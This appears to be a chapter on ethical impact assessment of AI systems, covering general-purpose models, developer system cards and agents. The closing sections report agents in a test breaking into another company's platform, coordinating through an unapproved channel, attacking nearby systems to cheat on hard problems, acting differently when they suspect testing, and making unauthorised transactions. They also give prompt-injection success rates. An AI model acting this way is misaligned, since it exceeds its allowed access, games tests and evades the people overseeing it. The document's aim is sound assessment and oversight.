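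Using an assessment as cover doesn't always work, and it carries some risk, at least if the people affected are paying attention. In Northern Ireland in the 1990s, officials only partly adopted a procedure for checking whether policies were fair to different communities. Researchers warned that both Protestants and Catholics might see it as an empty gesture, and that it could be politically damaging.

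Those who defend assessments without a veto cite three benefits. The first is delay. Young and Kneese consider a slower timetable valuable in itself, because it gives staff time to think and to hear from people they would not normally meet. This argument is convincing when a system could do serious damage, but less so when the system would help. If the hospital clinic's tool were safe, another three months of discussion would keep urgent patients waiting behind less urgent ones for that much longer.

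Publicity can give an assessment some of the influence it otherwise lacks. San José's staff told Young and Kneese that an open or earlier assessment could have answered some of the concerns raised in the *Guardian*. But newspapers are much more likely to write about cameras that look for homeless people than about a model that closes old insurance claims. The next city may also refuse to show its system to assessors who have briefed journalists.

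Assessment records can be useful long after a decision. Learning is the benefit of impact assessment that policy researchers report most often, and officials sometimes return to the same arguments years later. Reviewers at Stanford HAI label the risks in every proposal, so they know that bias came up as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Stanford HAI says applicants now get a form with questions about common problems, which many of the first year's researchers had asked for.

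A record also helps affected people hold an organisation to its commitments. If the benefits office writes that no correct claim will wait more than a week, a claimant who has waited three weeks can quote that promise to a journalist, a councillor or a judge. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to delete such promises before publication.

It would be fairly easy to discourage the use of assessments to justify decisions already made. The benefits office could publish its pre-assessment plan for the tool, with the date of any contract it had already signed, next to the plan it finally adopted. If the two plans were the same, the manager would have to explain what purpose the assessment had served.

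## Can a general-purpose model be assessed before its uses are known?

The benefits office, the clinic and the Canadian departments all knew what their systems were for. A **general-purpose model** is an AI model that can serve many tasks, and its developer doesn't know most of them when releasing it. Yet a team filling in UNESCO's questionnaire, or nearly any other, has to start with the system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect.

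OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, demonstrates uses as varied as filling in a US tax return, formatting a legal document, and looking for a flat and a paediatrician.

Suppose a secondary school with 600 pupils buys an essay tutor that a small software firm has built on such a model. Pupils submit drafts and get comments, and teachers get a weekly summary of each pupil's progress. Three standard questions then have very different answers for the model and for the tutor:

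| Question | The model by itself | The essay tutor |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Answering questions, writing, programming and operating a computer, among much else | Commenting on drafts and summarising pupils' progress |
| Where will people use it? | Anywhere with an internet connection, often inside other companies' products | In one school and in pupils' homes, during term |
| Whom may it affect? | Its users, and anyone they write about, advise, hire or attack | The pupils (including some still learning the language), their teachers and their parents |

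The answers for the model are correct, but nobody could identify a specific harm from them. A reader could identify several within minutes from the answers for the tutor. The tutor might rewrite so much for pupils still learning the language that their essays improve without the pupils becoming better writers. A teacher might move a pupil to a lower set because of a mistaken summary.

Even the school can't fully determine how the tutor will be used. A pupil working alone late at night may stop discussing an essay and start describing trouble at home, using a writing aid as a counsellor. The school has to decide beforehand whether anyone will see such messages.

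### Splitting the work

One answer is that the developer assesses the model and the deployer assesses the use. The developer can test properties that change little between uses, such as how easily outsiders can hijack the model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, accept this division because judging a finished application requires knowledge of its setting, which model developers often lack. They compare evaluations to standardised tests, in which the examiner fixes the criteria in advance, and assessments to essay exams, which leave room for unexpected findings.

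A developer can run standardised tests on a general-purpose model before release, but much of the written assessment has to wait until someone has a use in mind. In the review by Rismani and colleagues, every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy concerned how people interact with a system's output, so testing the model alone would miss all three.

For the split to work, the developer has to tell the software firm which ages and languages its tests covered, what failures remain and which safeguards were switched on. The firm has to pass this on to the school, along with the instructions it gives the model. The school then has to report how pupils actually use the tutor.

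A developer's safety tests for children may not apply to a school's use of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes stricter limits for users known or believed to be under 18. OpenAI ran its tests for this age group with those protections in place. If the software a school uses doesn't identify its users to the model as pupils, the school can't assume that the scores apply. The tests also cover only six subjects, such as self-harm and eating disorders, and don't measure whether pupils learn to write.

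A school that looks elsewhere for evidence will often find only a bare score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. None of the results for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) included the test plan or the limits on the run. The paper drew on leaderboards and shared data files, so it may have counted some settings as missing that a developer had given in a separate document, but a school would have to know where to find that document.

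Splitting the work also leaves a hard job to organisations with little capacity for it. A school with one IT technician can describe its pupils, but it can't test a model on 500 essays by second-language writers. An education ministry could do that once for all its schools, and each school would then consider only what is specific to it.

### Likely uses, and new ones

A ministry or a developer can assess a general-purpose model for a class of foreseeable uses. The assessor picks a field such as education or health, tests the model on typical tasks with typical users, and publishes the results for everyone who works in that field. Deployers have to tell the assessor what their typical tasks are, and the assessor has to state where the class ends, because a model's score on essay feedback is little evidence of how well it marks exams.

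Developers tend to choose classes based on their own worries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, is available to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. This is a sensible way to keep dangerous abilities from unapproved users, but it puts a school and a mortgage lender in the same class.

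Developers can also be slow to recognise a class of users. OpenAI first published dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026, nearly four years after it launched ChatGPT, although it was foreseeable that teenagers would use a chatbot for homework.

The remaining answer is to repeat the assessment as uses appear, which OpenAI partly does. On 29 September, 26 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. It also uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake to test for factual errors, so some information from use reaches testing. But users can flag only the mistakes they notice. A pupil who believes a wrong date for the French Revolution, for example, will not report it.

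Developers also have to tell deployers about changes. On 22 September OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. A hospital that had copied the original scores into its own assessment would still have the wrong ones unless someone had checked the change log.

The model may also change before the deployer has finished assessing it. OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that both were available the same day to customers on the company's education plan. Sol costs software firms a quarter as much as the new Astra, so the firm behind the essay tutor would have a good reason to switch, and the school might never hear about it. A contract could require the firm to announce any change of model and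 let the school try the tutor again before the change takes effect.

### What developers report

Reuel and colleagues' study of social impact evaluations, first released in November 2025, is the best evidence on how much of the assessment developers do themselves. The version presented at a machine learning conference in 2026 covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored each report on seven subjects, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

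| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of people who label data and moderate content | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, so every study they found had something on its subject, whereas a developer got a zero for every subject it left out. Without those zeros, the developers' reports average about 1.7. Developers' main failing is therefore that they leave subjects out, though they also give less detail than outsiders on the subjects they cover.

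Outsiders can make up for some of this, since anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes. But they can't observe what a developer pays the people who label its data, and the study found almost no outside evaluations of this. They also can't measure the electricity used in training without figures from the developer.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment is a touchy subject on which companies prefer to report nothing. A third pointed to the lack of meaningful tests for most social impacts. Ten interviews can't show how common these views are, but the pattern of reporting over time is consistent with them. Developers reported much less about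 environmental impacts after the third quarter of 2023, although they had already shown that they could report them.

The researchers recorded whether developers reported an evaluation but did not judge its quality. They also left out effects on trust, inequality and jobs, because these depend on how people use a model. A developer could therefore score 3 on all seven subjects and still have done only a small part of an ethical impact assessment.

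### A system card read as an impact assessment

The GPT-6 Astra card is far more detailed than most of the reports in that sample. OpenAI didn't write it as an ethical impact assessment, but for a school or a hospital it may be the closest thing available. The table compares it with questions UNESCO's questionnaire would raise.

| Question | What the GPT-6 Astra card offers |
|---|---|
| What is the system for? | No single purpose; tests for selected uses, including health advice, coding and office work |
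| Whom may it affect? | Tests on users under 18 and users in distress; no survey of people who never use it |
| How secure is it? | Extensive tests by OpenAI and outsiders |
| Can people oversee it? | Monitoring, and an admission that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor |
| Does it work equally well for different groups? | No section in the main safety chapters |
| What does it cost the environment? | No section in the main safety chapters |
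| Whom did the developer consult? | Specialist testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute; no section on consulting affected people |
| Is AI needed at all? | No comparison with doing without it |

OpenAI's contents list has nine sections before the assessment of dangerous capabilities, and none is about bias, energy or the people who label data. OpenAI may have examined these subjects without publishing the results, or covered them under another heading. The list is similar to the 2025 study's finding that developers reported most often on sensitive content.

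OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities near the front. This emphasis makes sense, because a model that can break into well-protected computers has that ability in every school and office that uses it, and the developer is best placed to find it. But the energy used in training and the treatment of data workers don't depend on how the model will be used either. The developer could report both before knowing any of the model's uses, so the difficulty of assessing a general-purpose model is not a reason to leave them out.

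The comparisons in the card are also of limited use to a deployer. OpenAI mostly compares GPT-6 Astra with its own previous models, and finds, for example, that it gives safer answers to teenagers than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Comparing two models cannot show how pupils would do with the tutor compared with a teacher's comments on fewer drafts, which the school needs to know to judge the tutor's impact.

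Results also depend on who does the testing and how. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in material such as web pages. On a set of attacks from Gray Swan, a security testing company, attackers allowed 15 tries had an estimated success rate of 8.5%. Both figures can be right because they measure different things, but a school that saw only the first would probably underestimate the risk.

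### Agents

Unlike an essay tutor, which answers when a pupil writes to it, an agent may work for days, open websites, send messages and use other programs. A team that assessed it in one setting may therefore find it acting in another. Small risks also add up. If an agent did something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and carried out 50 tasks a day, it would cause harm about once every 20 days on average, and a trial of 100 tasks would most likely miss it.

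In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and found that many supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board that nobody had approved. A conventional assessment would have helped little, because a review scheduled for the product's launch would have come after the break-in, and a list of those affected by an internal experiment would probably not have included another company.

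OpenAI has since assessed internal use in its own right. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass tests of its behaviour, and the company paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of events outside the original test. It explained that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

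After the break-in, OpenAI also built a test in which a model faces extremely hard problems and could cheat by attacking nearby systems. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result doesn't show that it would stay within every limit in other settings. Models may also behave differently in real use than in situations they identify as likely tests, which makes pre-release results harder to interpret.

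Nobody can list everything an agent will do, so a deployer may do better to assess what the agent *could* do with the access it has. Suppose a school wants an agent to arrange parents' evenings. The school could let the agent read the timetable but not pupils' records, have a secretary approve each email, and end the agent's access when the evenings are over.

OpenAI's workplace tests suggest that such conditions matter. When testers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so neither figure predicts the rate in a school, and a written policy works only if the model follows it. Withholding the pupils' records is safer, but that safeguard could also fail, as the isolation of the agents did in July.
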